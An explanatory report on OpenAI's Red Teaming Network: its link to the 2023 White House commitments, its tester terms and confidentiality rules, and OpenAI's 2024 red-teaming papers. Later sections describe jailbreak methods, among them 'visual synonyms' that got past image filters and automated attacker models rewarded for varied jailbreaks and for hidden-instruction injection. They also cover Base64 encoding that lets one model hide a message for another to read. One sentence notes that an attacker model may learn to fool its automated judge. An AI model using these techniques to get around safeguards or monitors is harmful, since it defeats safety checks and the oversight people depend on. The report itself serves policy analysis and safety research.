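# OpenAI's Red Teaming Network and its 2023 White House commitment

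## What did OpenAI promise the White House, and did it present the network as keeping that promise?

The OpenAI Red Teaming Network is a pool of outside experts whom OpenAI can hire to look for dangers in its AI models. OpenAI opened it to applications on 19 September 2023. On 21 July that year, OpenAI and six other companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft) had made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The first was to test their models in-house and with outside help, including from independent experts.

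OpenAI promised the White House outside testing in July 2023 and launched the Red Teaming Network that September. It may well have built the network to keep that promise, but it did not say so at the launch, and it has only come close to saying so in its main statements since then. In October 2023 it listed the network in a progress report that also covered the commitments, but it did not describe the network as fulfilling the promise there or in its later statements to governments.

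### What OpenAI means by red teaming

Red teaming is named after military and security exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. With AI, it means probing a system in a structured way to find harmful outputs, dangerous abilities or ways past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, defines it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" and includes threats to infrastructure among the things to look for.

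Internal red teaming is done by the developer's own staff, and external red teaming by people from outside, whom the developer usually chooses and pays. Either group can write prompts and judge the answers by hand, or have AI models generate the attacks and often grade the results. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also describes a mixed method, in which people write a first set of attacks and a model uses them to generate more. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example of automated red teaming, in which one model generates forbidden requests, such as how to steal a car, and a second is trained to get ChatGPT to answer them. The second model is rewarded for succeeding, and also for attacks unlike its earlier ones, because automated attackers tend to repeat the same attacks.

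Whether testing meets the White House promise depends on who does it. Automated attacks that OpenAI's own staff run are internal testing, no matter how many or how clever they are.

In a footnote to the launch announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that red teaming can refer to several different activities: discovering what a model can do, stress-testing its safeguards, attacking it automatically with other language models, and giving an opinion on how serious a particular weakness is. It wrote that it was working towards clearer terms, on the advice of the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, "especially to avoid false assurances", but it kept "red team" for simplicity.

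The worry is reasonable. Someone who reads that experts red teamed a model may imagine that they attacked the finished product and failed to break it, when perhaps they spent a few hours exploring an early version. OpenAI told NIST that red teaming alone cannot measure how likely a model is to produce harmful content, or how severe the harm would be, so a company could fully keep a promise to red team and still know little about how safe its model is.

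OpenAI later narrowed its definition of red teaming. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term for stress-testing specific safeguards, and uses "subject-matter expert probing" for experts trying out a model's abilities in their own field. Some of what OpenAI called red teaming in 2023 doesn't fit the newer definition. OpenAI made the July promise and launched the network while it was still using the broader one.

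### Outside testers before the network

OpenAI was using outside testers well before it promised the White House that it would. In February 2022, before releasing its image generator DALL-E 2, it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to a news article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Ahmad and colleagues write that the testers got past the defences against sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like forbidden ones, and that OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment.

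For GPT-4, a language model released in March 2023, OpenAI again assembled outside testers and gave them more alarming questions. In an update for that autumn's AI Safety Summit in Britain, OpenAI (2023) listed four: whether the model could help people develop nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, whether it increased cyber risk, what dangers came from giving it tools, and whether it could replicate itself. On weapons, testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines and found that it sometimes saved several hours of research, though access to the model was not enough by itself to produce a weapon. Contracted cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at building exploits for them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, got early access and found early versions ineffective at replicating on their own.

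OpenAI had picked testers separately for each release. When it announced the network, it contrasted the new arrangement with these "one-off engagements and selection processes prior to major model deployments".

### What the companies promised

The first of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* is about testing, and OpenAI posted the same wording on its own site. It begins by committing companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security, so a company that relied only on its own employees would break it.

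A few lines later, the companies committed to building a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" red-teaming programme, involving "independent domain experts" in it, and applying it to every major new model release within scope. Much of this wording is open to interpretation. The White House did not define "independent", so it is unclear whether a tester whom the company picks, pays and binds to secrecy qualifies. It also did not define "major" or set a minimum number of experts or hours. The clause does not require a standing pool of experts, so a company could meet it by recruiting a new group for each release, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Nothing in the clause specifies when testing must happen, and the requirement that companies make products safe before public release appears only in the preamble.

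The companies also agreed to give "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop or obtain
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- the effects of tool use and of systems interacting, including control of physical equipment
- the capacity of models to copy themselves
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

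The first four are very close to the questions that outside testers had already put to GPT-4. OpenAI wrote its summary of those tests after July 2023 and may have chosen its headings to fit, but the tests took place before GPT-4's release, and so before the promise. A good part of the first commitment therefore described what OpenAI was already doing.

The first commitment requires companies to disclose only their procedures for red teaming and safety work. The sixth requires them to publish reports on every significant new release within scope, including the results of the adversarial testing they used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. They may withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Neither commitment requires a company to name its testers or explain where it found them, so OpenAI could use the network on every release and satisfy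 both disclosure requirements without mentioning it.

These promises apply only to some models. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. A smaller, cheaper model than GPT-4 is not covered. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means July 2023, nearly every later flagship is covered, but if it means the day of release, a model launched just after a rival's stronger one is not. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version for a further group of companies, avoids that exemption by comparing each new model with the company's own best, but OpenAI signed the July version.

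The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House did not specify whose regulations, or who would decide whether they were similar enough. OpenAI now has a document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If those rules count, the July promise may have expired. The framework's language on outside testing is weaker than that promise. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and it does not name the network.

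No one had the power to enforce the promise. The White House attached no penalties and called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien pointed out soon afterwards that the companies had not agreed how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release. The companies had also not agreed to let outsiders test the version about to be released, rather than an earlier one that might still change. Ee and O'Brien doubted that the commitments would have much force without legislation.

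Journalists and academics were left to check whether the companies kept their promises. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored the companies on their public disclosures and ranked OpenAI first, with 83%. That score covers all eight commitments, so it doesn't show whether the network contributed to it.

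### How OpenAI linked the network to the promise

OpenAI's September 2023 announcement did not mention the White House or the commitments, and neither did the text of another version, *Red Teaming Network*. OpenAI described the network as "a more formal effort" that built on its earlier work on DALL-E 2 and GPT-4. It said the network would complement "externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits", but did not suggest that any such practice had prompted it.

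Launch coverage described the network as OpenAI had. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023) called it an effort to identify risks and make ChatGPT and DALL-E safer. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Red Teaming Network to root out AI risks* described how members would work, their pay and non-disclosure agreements.

The omission proves little by itself, because this was a recruitment notice for experts around the world, many of whom had no particular reason to care about an American pledge. What OpenAI reported to governments five weeks later is better evidence.

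The update for the British summit, dated 26 October 2023, is the strongest evidence of a link between the network and the White House commitments. In a post introducing the update, OpenAI described it as an account of progress on frontier safety, "including work within the scope of our voluntary commitments". Under the heading of model evaluations and red teaming, OpenAI wrote that it had "shared an open call" for the network. It therefore counted the network as progress in a report that was partly about the July promises, but the word "including" implies that some of the work in the report lay outside them.

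OpenAI was more exact about the details. It used the phrase "within the scope of our voluntary commitments" for its tests of whether DALL-E 3, its new image generator and first major release since July, could supply visual information for making weapons. The next sentence, about the network, does not use that phrase. Elsewhere in the update, OpenAI tied the commitments to its published safety reports, a working group on disclosing dangerous capabilities and research on detecting AI-made images. The network could hardly have contributed to the DALL-E 3 tests, because OpenAI published its findings on that model two weeks after it began taking applications to join the network.

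Those findings do show that the company had the White House list in mind. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains in a footnote that testers had not concentrated on tool use or self-replication because an image generator did not meaningfully change the risk in those areas. Both items come from the July text, and it is hard to see another reason to mention self-replication in connection with an image generator.

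The policy archive AGORA keeps a copy of the October update under a summary that describes the whole document as progress on "realizing" the July commitments. AGORA's editors chose that wording, which could be mistaken for OpenAI's.

OpenAI and its partners explicitly linked other work to the July commitments, but the October update contains no comparable statement about the network. In OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates*, the industry group that OpenAI had founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft called its new AI Safety Fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment", meaning the July pledge to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. OpenAI also cited the relevant July commitment when it explained its work on labelling AI-made images in a case study for the nonprofit Partnership on AI (2024).

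OpenAI came closest to presenting its testing as keeping the promise in a statement by Aleksander Mądry, then head of its Preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risks. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a Senate forum on 6 December that "this is also one more way in which we are meeting our voluntary commitments". "This" most naturally refers to the Preparedness work, which takes up most of the statement. But the sentence just before the quoted one lists other safety efforts, including "red-teaming our models" and releasing system cards, the safety reports that accompany launches. Even if "this" covers those efforts too, Mądry was claiming credit for red teaming in general and did not name the network.

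Throughout 2024, OpenAI tended to mention either the network or the promise, but not both. In its February submission to NIST, it described the network's call for applicants and selection criteria but did not mention the July 2023 commitments. In a May safety update for the AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it tested models internally and externally before release, according to its Preparedness Framework "and voluntary commitments". It also wrote that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess GPT-4o, but did not say whether they came from the network. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had joined other labs in July 2023 in "a commitment to invest further in red teaming", again without naming the network.

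OpenAI again mentioned the network alongside voluntary commitments in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which it prepared for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. OpenAI said at the outset that it was reporting on the commitments from the summits at Bletchley, in November 2023, and Seoul, and it did not mention the White House. Under "External Testing" it linked to the network's page and described an "extensive" network that helped to identify cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and societal harms. Those areas overlap with the July list, but so would almost any list of AI risks.

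Yet in the Paris document, OpenAI was evidently still measuring its safety reports against the July 2023 promise. It wrote that "since signing the voluntary commitments" it had released a series of system cards, starting with DALL-E 3. That card came out on 3 October 2023, a month before the Bletchley summit, so OpenAI must have meant the commitments it made to the White House. The document's description of what a system card contains also follows the sixth July commitment almost word for word. OpenAI discussed the network in a different passage and did not connect it to the promise.

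Two months later OpenAI answered a questionnaire under the G7's Hiroshima process, a reporting scheme for AI developers. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI replied "Yes" when asked whether it drew on independent outside expertise to assess risks, and referred readers to its answer on testing, where it names the network before any other outside group. OpenAI thus offered the network to governments as evidence of independent testing, which is very nearly what it had promised in July 2023. It did not mention that promise in either answer.

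## What did the September 2023 call offer experts, and what did it ask of them?

OpenAI offered experts occasional paid work on its models but did not promise any particular assignment. In return, it asked them to contribute their expertise for a few hours a year and, in most or all cases, to keep their findings confidential. People have argued most about the confidentiality, because OpenAI had told the White House that "independent" experts would take part in its testing.

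### A standing pool

OpenAI wanted to replace its one-off recruitment with a "bench of subject matter experts" it could call on at any time. A member might test a new model or investigate a single issue in a model already in public use. Between OpenAI's testing campaigns, members could discuss red-teaming practices and findings with one another.

OpenAI would decide who tested what. It told applicants not to expect to work on every new model, and it did not promise anyone a particular one. It would pick people who suited each project and try to bring in new perspectives in later campaigns. That is a sensible way to stop the same few people from testing everything, but a member could wait a year or more without hearing from OpenAI. The number of members would therefore be a poor measure of how much testing they did.

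OpenAI meant the network to complement third-party audits, in which someone outside the company sets the requirements. Network members work on projects that OpenAI commissions.

### Who could apply

The call lists 26 fields of interest and adds that others are welcome. They fall roughly into four groups:

- science and technology: biology, chemistry, physics, computer science, cybersecurity, biometrics, human-computer interaction, steganography (hiding messages inside other content) and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend)
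- the study of people and societies: psychology, cognitive science, sociology, anthropology, economics, political science, and languages and linguistics
- professions: law, healthcare, education and finance
- particular harms and uses: child safety, fairness and bias, misinformation and disinformation, persuasion, political use and privacy

OpenAI used the list again in its 2024 system card for GPT-4o.

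Applicants needed demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety and no conflicts of interest. OpenAI did not explain what would count as a conflict. It did not require technical ability or experience with AI. It also sought people from under-represented groups, people from many parts of the world and speakers of more than one language.

The testing of GPT-4 had shown why testers' locations and languages mattered. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the roughly 50 outside testers for *OpenAI's red team*, published in the Financial Times, and found that they lived mostly in the United States and Europe. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, noticed a discriminatory tone in some of the model's answers. Roya Pakzad, who tested in English and Farsi, found that the model made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi, which a team that spoke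 only English would have missed.

OpenAI accepted members on a rolling basis until applications closed on 1 December 2023. It aimed to answer every applicant by the end of the year and left open the possibility of another round. It pointed people who wanted to help in other ways to a programme of free credits for researchers and to its public collection of model tests, one of which measures how well an AI system can trick another into saying a secret word.

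### Hours and pay

OpenAI would agree on the amount of work with each member, and it could be as little as 5 to 10 hours a year. By comparison, the GPT-4 testers whom Murgia interviewed had each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, long enough for those working on security to see its answers become considerably safer. A member who gave only five hours a year could test one version of a model in her own field, but would struggle to follow it through successive versions.

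OpenAI promised to pay members for projects they took part in, but it gave no rate and did not mention a retainer between projects. The best available guide is its GPT-4 testing, for which most of the testers interviewed by the Financial Times received about $100 an hour. At that rate, a member who worked 5 to 10 hours a year would earn $500 to $1,000. OpenAI may have paid the network more or less, but sums of that size seem unlikely to sway an established professor or lawyer. Early access to new models and the prospect of another invitation may well be worth more to them.

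Some outsiders tested OpenAI's products without pay. On 26 November 2024, a group of artists gave the public access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, in protest at what they called unpaid research and development. In their open letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback for nothing, while a few would win a screening of their films and a small reward. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. OpenAI shut down early access after three hours. According to Quartz, it replied that taking part was voluntary and that artists had no obligation to give feedback or use the tool.

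The letter does not name the network, and there is no known link between the artists and the network. The two are easy to connect because the artists wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", and a later page by the protesters, Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction, called the scheme a red-teaming initiative. But according to Quartz, OpenAI had listed red teamers and visual artists as separate groups with access to Sora. *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) described the protesters as volunteer beta testers. If they had been network members on a red-teaming project, the terms of the call would have entitled them to pay.

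### What members could make public

OpenAI said that membership "won't restrict you from publishing your research or pursuing other opportunities", but then said that red-teaming work is often covered by a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which bars testers from revealing what they learn, or may "remain confidential for an indefinite period".

The two are compatible if "your research" means work a member does outside the network. A linguist in the network could then keep publishing about language models, but not about what she saw in a model OpenAI showed her. The call is less consistent about how often the NDA applies. OpenAI says "often" in the main text, but in the FAQ it says without qualification that network members work under an NDA. It adds there that it has published many red-teaming findings itself, in system cards and blog posts. Findings could therefore reach the public, but OpenAI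 would decide which ones to publish and how to word them.

SiliconANGLE reported at the launch that members would remain anonymous. The call contains no such condition.

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with third-party assessors, which are outside organisations that evaluate a model with their own methods. Network members are individuals recruited into OpenAI's own campaigns, and their contracts may differ, but the excerpts are the most detailed guide to what OpenAI asks of outsiders who see its models early.

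Assessors may use their work in non-commercial research and academic papers, but they must reveal nothing confidential and must get OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract and any model that OpenAI has not released to the public by the proposed publication date, along with its outputs and whatever the assessor discovers by using it. An unreleased version or snapshot of a model counts as an unreleased model. Developers commonly keep changing a model between testing and launch, so the version an assessor tested may never become public, and her results can stay confidential long after the product is on sale.

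Another excerpt has looser terms. It uses different names for the parties, so it probably comes from a different contract. The duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish results from the generally available version of a model without approval. They may also disclose what a law or court requires if they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

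### An example

Suppose a chemist in the network finds that an unreleased model will help a beginner make a toxic gas. She can immediately tell OpenAI, which pays her to find such problems. She may be able to discuss the problem with other members, but the call mentions only "general" practices and findings, and her NDA could rule out the details. Before the release, she can't warn anyone else without OpenAI's agreement, which she needs in writing if her contract resembles the assessors'.

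If OpenAI has not fixed the fault by the time it releases the model, she can look for it again in the public version, as any customer could, and under the more generous excerpt she can publish what she finds without asking permission. OpenAI described much the same arrangement in a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Evaluators could publish tests they ran independently on the deployed model, but results from the red-teaming period were under NDA or needed prior approval.

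If OpenAI has fixed the fault, she cannot reproduce it in the released version. Her evidence comes from a version the public never had, so she still needs approval to reveal that the problem existed, or that OpenAI learned of it only a week before launch. She might be free to speak after two years if her contract limits confidentiality to that period and the finding is not a trade secret.

Her position is hardest if OpenAI is about to release the model without fixing the fault. The published excerpts allow her to obey a court order but contain no exception for going to a regulator or a journalist on her own initiative. Whistleblower law might protect her, depending on where she lives, but OpenAI could stop inviting her either way.

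Before the network existed, OpenAI removed Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur, from its GPT-4 testing programme over conversations he had had, according to the outline of his story in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*. Labenz had tested the model before its release and was alarmed by how readily it gave harmful information and by how little a supposedly safer version improved on this. He talked to AI experts about it and urged a member of OpenAI's board to look into it. It is unclear from the outline whether OpenAI objected to his contact with the board member or with the outside experts. Labenz also thought OpenAI took safety more seriously afterwards.

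OpenAI does often give permission to publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several reports on them. For its report on GPT-5, METR removed some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some details of the information OpenAI had supplied. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected the report's conclusions or tone. In a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. An organisation with METR's reputation can insist on such a notice, but that would be harder for an individual doing five hours of work under a contract whose terms may be secret.

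### The dispute over independence

Critics argue that people whom a company selects, pays and binds to secrecy are not independent of it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes in-house testing, contracted or "second-party" testing, and independent "third-party" testing. Network members are second-party testers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) calls it laudable to invite outsiders to test models before release, but warns of favouritism and conflicts of interest when a company picks its own testers.

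Payment is probably a smaller problem than OpenAI's control over the terms of evaluation. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and still needed OpenAI's approval to publish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that the company controls the terms whether it pays evaluators or merely invites them. Refusing to pay would also exclude people who cannot afford to work for nothing, and the Sora artists' complaint shows how unpaid work can look to the people asked to do it.

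The hope of being asked back may influence testers more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings or disclosures that might jeopardize their access to future models. Network members have particular reason to feel this pressure, because OpenAI selects testers anew for each campaign and promised no one a place. This argument rests on incentives and does not show that any member has softened a finding.

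Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies protect researchers they have not chosen. Under a legal "safe harbour", a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows set rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical one, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for this testing. OpenAI extended its own legal protection to some research on model safety after reading an early draft. The proposal covers models that are already public, so it would not release the chemist from her NDA, but it would help other people find the same fault after the launch.

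Companies have a serious reason to resist demands for openness, because anyone who wants a weapon recipe could follow a detailed account of how to get one out of a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives that reason for not publishing everything, and adds that some safety information, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. The two concerns don't justify the same amount of secrecy. The danger of spreading an attack is a good reason to withhold the method and to delay any announcement until there is a fix, but not to conceal indefinitely that a tester found a serious fault.

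Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the information a company most wants to protect can be what outsiders need to judge a risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that this overlap had led to arguments and redactions, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI responded that it did not want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details. However, four months earlier it had required METR to get its approval for a whole post.

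Some assessors have since negotiated terms that protect secrets without giving OpenAI full control over what they report. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to examine OpenAI's alignment tests from inside the company. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside the company. But Transluce controls the rest of its report, can state publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and will give an unredacted version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Another assessor, Apollo Research, secured a term that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The 2023 call offered network members none of these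 rights.

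## What do OpenAI's 2024 papers on red teaming say about the network?

OpenAI published two papers on red teaming in November 2024, 14 months after it launched the network. The paper on external red teaming refers to the network once, in a citation, and the paper on automated red teaming does not refer to it.

Ahmad and colleagues cite OpenAI's web page about the network, as reference 25, in a list of the kinds of outsiders who can test a model. The citation is for individuals with "expertise in adversarial testing or relevant domain knowledge". The other kinds are academic groups, firms that specialise in red teaming, and members of the public competing for prizes. Ahmad and colleagues do not give the number of members, the share of applicants accepted or the rate of pay, or explain how OpenAI runs the pool. Their figures and appendix contain nothing more about the network. They dated the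 paper 21 November 2024, although the preprint server arXiv lists it under March 2025.

The paper is partly an account of OpenAI's own external red teaming, and a description of its pool of testers would fit naturally in the passage on choosing them. The paper is also partly a guide for other developers, who have little use for those details. OpenAI had announced the network as an alternative to recruiting new testers for each release. In the paper, every campaign begins with choosing a group, but it is unclear whether OpenAI picks that group from the network, recruits new people or does both.

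### Two earlier mentions

OpenAI had written slightly more about the network in its February 2024 submission to NIST. It told the agency that it had called for applicants in 2023, and it repeated the selection criteria almost word for word. In a footnote, it explained that "expert" covers lived experience as well as knowledge of a field. OpenAI did not tell NIST how many people it had accepted, though it would already have known if it had kept to its schedule for answering applicants.

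In March 2024 Lama Ahmad, the white paper's first author and the head of OpenAI's red teaming efforts, spoke to the OpenAI Forum, a community the company runs for people from many professions. The page advertising the talk, OpenAI's *Virtual Event*, titles her half-hour slot "Red Teaming AI Systems & the Red Teaming Network" and says she would introduce the network. She may well have done so, but OpenAI's written summary, *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), doesn't mention the network, even in the passages about outside experts.

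### How a campaign works

The white paper is still the fullest account of the kind of campaign a network member would join. Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for bringing in outsiders:

- They discover new risks. Testers found, for example, that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's own voice.
- They look for ways past existing safeguards.
- They supply specialist knowledge. Scientists assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments.
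- They give an independent opinion, which is meant to increase trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

Ahmad and colleagues do not discuss whether people whom OpenAI chooses and pays are independent enough for that last purpose.

OpenAI's staff usually make the first decisions about what to test, because they have seen the early results and have expectations about where a new model will be stronger. For each area, they try to work out what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who would cause the harm. The paper's appendix suggests questions for 16 areas. In law and medicine, for instance, testers might check whether a model has become overconfident or invents more citations.

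The answers affect who joins the group. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and biased images. The outside testers can narrow or widen the list once they start work.

Ahmad and colleagues also suggest using internal testers where intellectual property or legal concerns make external testing impractical, although the July 2023 commitments call for both internal and external testing.

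OpenAI next decides which version of the model to give testers. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do and leaves time to act on the findings. But early versions are harder to use, may not show everything the finished model can do, and differ from what the public will get, so some findings will be obsolete by launch. A nearly finished version lets testers attack the safeguards, though it may lack the monitoring and enforcement that OpenAI adds to the live product. Only the released product has all of its protections, but the public is already using it by then.

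It makes sense to test several versions, since no single one solves this problem. OpenAI told NIST that it brought testers in "as early as is reasonable" and could run further rounds once safeguards were in place. One GPT-4o tester interviewed for Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* was asked to try five or six versions over three months.

Testers receive instructions, which may leave them free to explore or specify the threats to look for. They can use the model through a programming interface, which lets them send prompts automatically, or through the ordinary ChatGPT page, which shows them what a customer would see. Ahmad and colleagues also show a specialised platform that displays several answers side by side, with set questions about them. Testers usually record each finding in a fixed format, with the prompt, the answer, the type of problem, a risk rating and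 the reasons for it.

After the campaign, OpenAI's teams decide whether each example breaks one of the company's policies. If no policy applies, they can write one or change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues accept that testers and the company may disagree about what is safe or acceptable, but describe no procedure for a tester to challenge the company's decision.

### From a tester's prompt to an automated test

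At the Forum, Ahmad described red teaming as a measurement tool for tracking risks over time, according to OpenAI's summary. A month earlier, OpenAI had told NIST that red teaming alone cannot show how likely or severe a harm is, which seems to conflict with Ahmad's description. Both statements can be true if the measuring is done later, with automated tests that OpenAI builds from the testers' findings.

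OpenAI told NIST that the extra stage is necessary because expert testers cover many risks without going deeply into any of them, so they may produce only a few examples of a given problem. OpenAI can treat those examples as "seeds" and generate many more like them. People, usually experts in the field, then label a reference set that OpenAI can use to check later models for the same problem.

DALL-E 3 is the white paper's main example. When a user requests an image in ChatGPT, ChatGPT either refuses or writes a more detailed prompt for DALL-E 3. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers found gaps in the protections against misleading images, sexually explicit images and images of self-harm. For some of these areas, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a larger set of prompts similar to the testers'. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether ChatGPT had refused each forbidden request or made it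 acceptable by rewriting it.

Suppose a tester gets DALL-E 3 to make a fake photograph of a politician being arrested. GPT-4 writes hundreds of variations on the prompt, with other politicians and scandals. OpenAI runs them all through ChatGPT, and the classifier counts how often ChatGPT refuses or removes the politician's name. After each change to the system, OpenAI can rerun the whole set without calling the tester back.

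This is a good use of an expert's time, but GPT-4 wrote the extra prompts, powered the version of ChatGPT being tested, and judged the results. If GPT-4 failed to recognise some kind of harmful request, all three stages could miss it. The testers' original prompts are a partial safeguard because people wrote them.

OpenAI's 2023 system card for DALL-E 3 does not describe how the testers contributed to these evaluations. It lists two main sources for the test prompts, early users and synthetic data from GPT-4, but does not mention that testers' prompts had seeded some of the synthetic data. It does report how well a detector for sexual images performed on a set labelled "redteam2", which presumably came from red teaming.

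Testers' findings can also prompt new research. When testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns data into letters, digits and symbols, OpenAI investigated whether one model could disguise a message for another to read.

### The limits OpenAI admitted

Ahmad and colleagues name six limits and risks of red teaming. Findings become outdated because developers keep changing their models after the tests. Campaigns take time and money that smaller organisations may not have. Details of a new attack can help people who want to use it. As models improve, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and may have to work harder to get a dangerous answer.

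People who spend their time thinking like attackers and reading harmful material can suffer psychologically, and Ahmad and colleagues are especially worried about members of marginalised groups. They call mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent "crucial". The 2023 call promised to pay network members but did not mention mental health resources or informed consent.

Testers may also gain an unfair advantage in research or business by seeing new models early. A standing pool could make this worse by repeatedly giving the same people early access, although OpenAI's plan to bring new perspectives into later campaigns should help. Ahmad and colleagues write that the problem "needs addressing" but propose no remedy.

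In its post announcing the two papers, OpenAI listed only three limits: stale findings, dangerous information and the growing expertise testers need. It left out the cost and both problems involving testers.

The post also omits the most important concession in Ahmad and colleagues' white paper, that red teaming needs to be paired with "externally specified thresholds" and with ways of holding someone accountable for the risks testers discover. Someone outside the company would set such a threshold, specifying in advance how serious a finding must be before the company has to delay or change a release. Ee and O'Brien had complained in 2023 that the White House commitments contained no such thresholds. Without them, a tester can find and fully document a serious fault and still have no effect on the launch. OpenAI had told NIST only that testers' insights "may help inform leadership decision-making"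 about releasing features.

### Attacks written by a model

Ahmad and colleagues hope that automation will ease some of these limits by leaving people more time for the hardest problems. The companion paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), gives the details of OpenAI's automated method, in which one model sets the goals and a second learns to carry out the attacks. It compares this method with two others. One is ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards an attacker only for success, and the other is prompting a model for attacks, which produces varied attacks that hardly ever work.

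Each goal comes with a yes-or-no question for judging success, such as "Does this text urge daily exercise?" The attacker tries several times at each goal, and its reward is a product of four scores:

reward = success × similarity to an example attack × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity score applies only to the first attempt at a goal, and the difference score only to later ones. Because the scores are multiplied, the attacker cannot make up for repeating itself by succeeding more often. In one version, Beutel and colleagues remove the subject of each attack before comparing it with earlier ones, so the attacker has to vary its tactics rather than just swap one crime for another.

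The attackers were models about the size of GPT-3.5, and their target was GPT-4 Turbo. They had no safety training, because it might have made them refuse to attack. In the main test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, an attack counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation system flagged the answer as harmful. Attacks were also scored for diversity, with higher scores for more varied attacks.

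| Method | Successful attacks | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 |
| Earlier method that penalises repetition | 69% | 0.08 |
| New method, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 |
| New method, rewarded for varied tactics | 79% | 0.14 |

The new method's attacks succeed somewhat less often but are much more varied. However, they often didn't match their assigned goals. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the answers did what each goal required, the success rate of the two multi-attempt versions fell to 3%. One attacker's goal was to get the model to justify running someone over with a car, but by the tenth attempt its prompt was about tax refund fraud.

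The method stayed closer to its goals on a second task, which was to hide instructions in web pages or other material that a model reads for a user. The yes-or-no question was the only measure of success on this task, and the best version succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 2% for simple prompting. Beutel and colleagues warn that results varied considerably between training runs, and that an attacker may learn to fool the automated judge instead of the model under attack.

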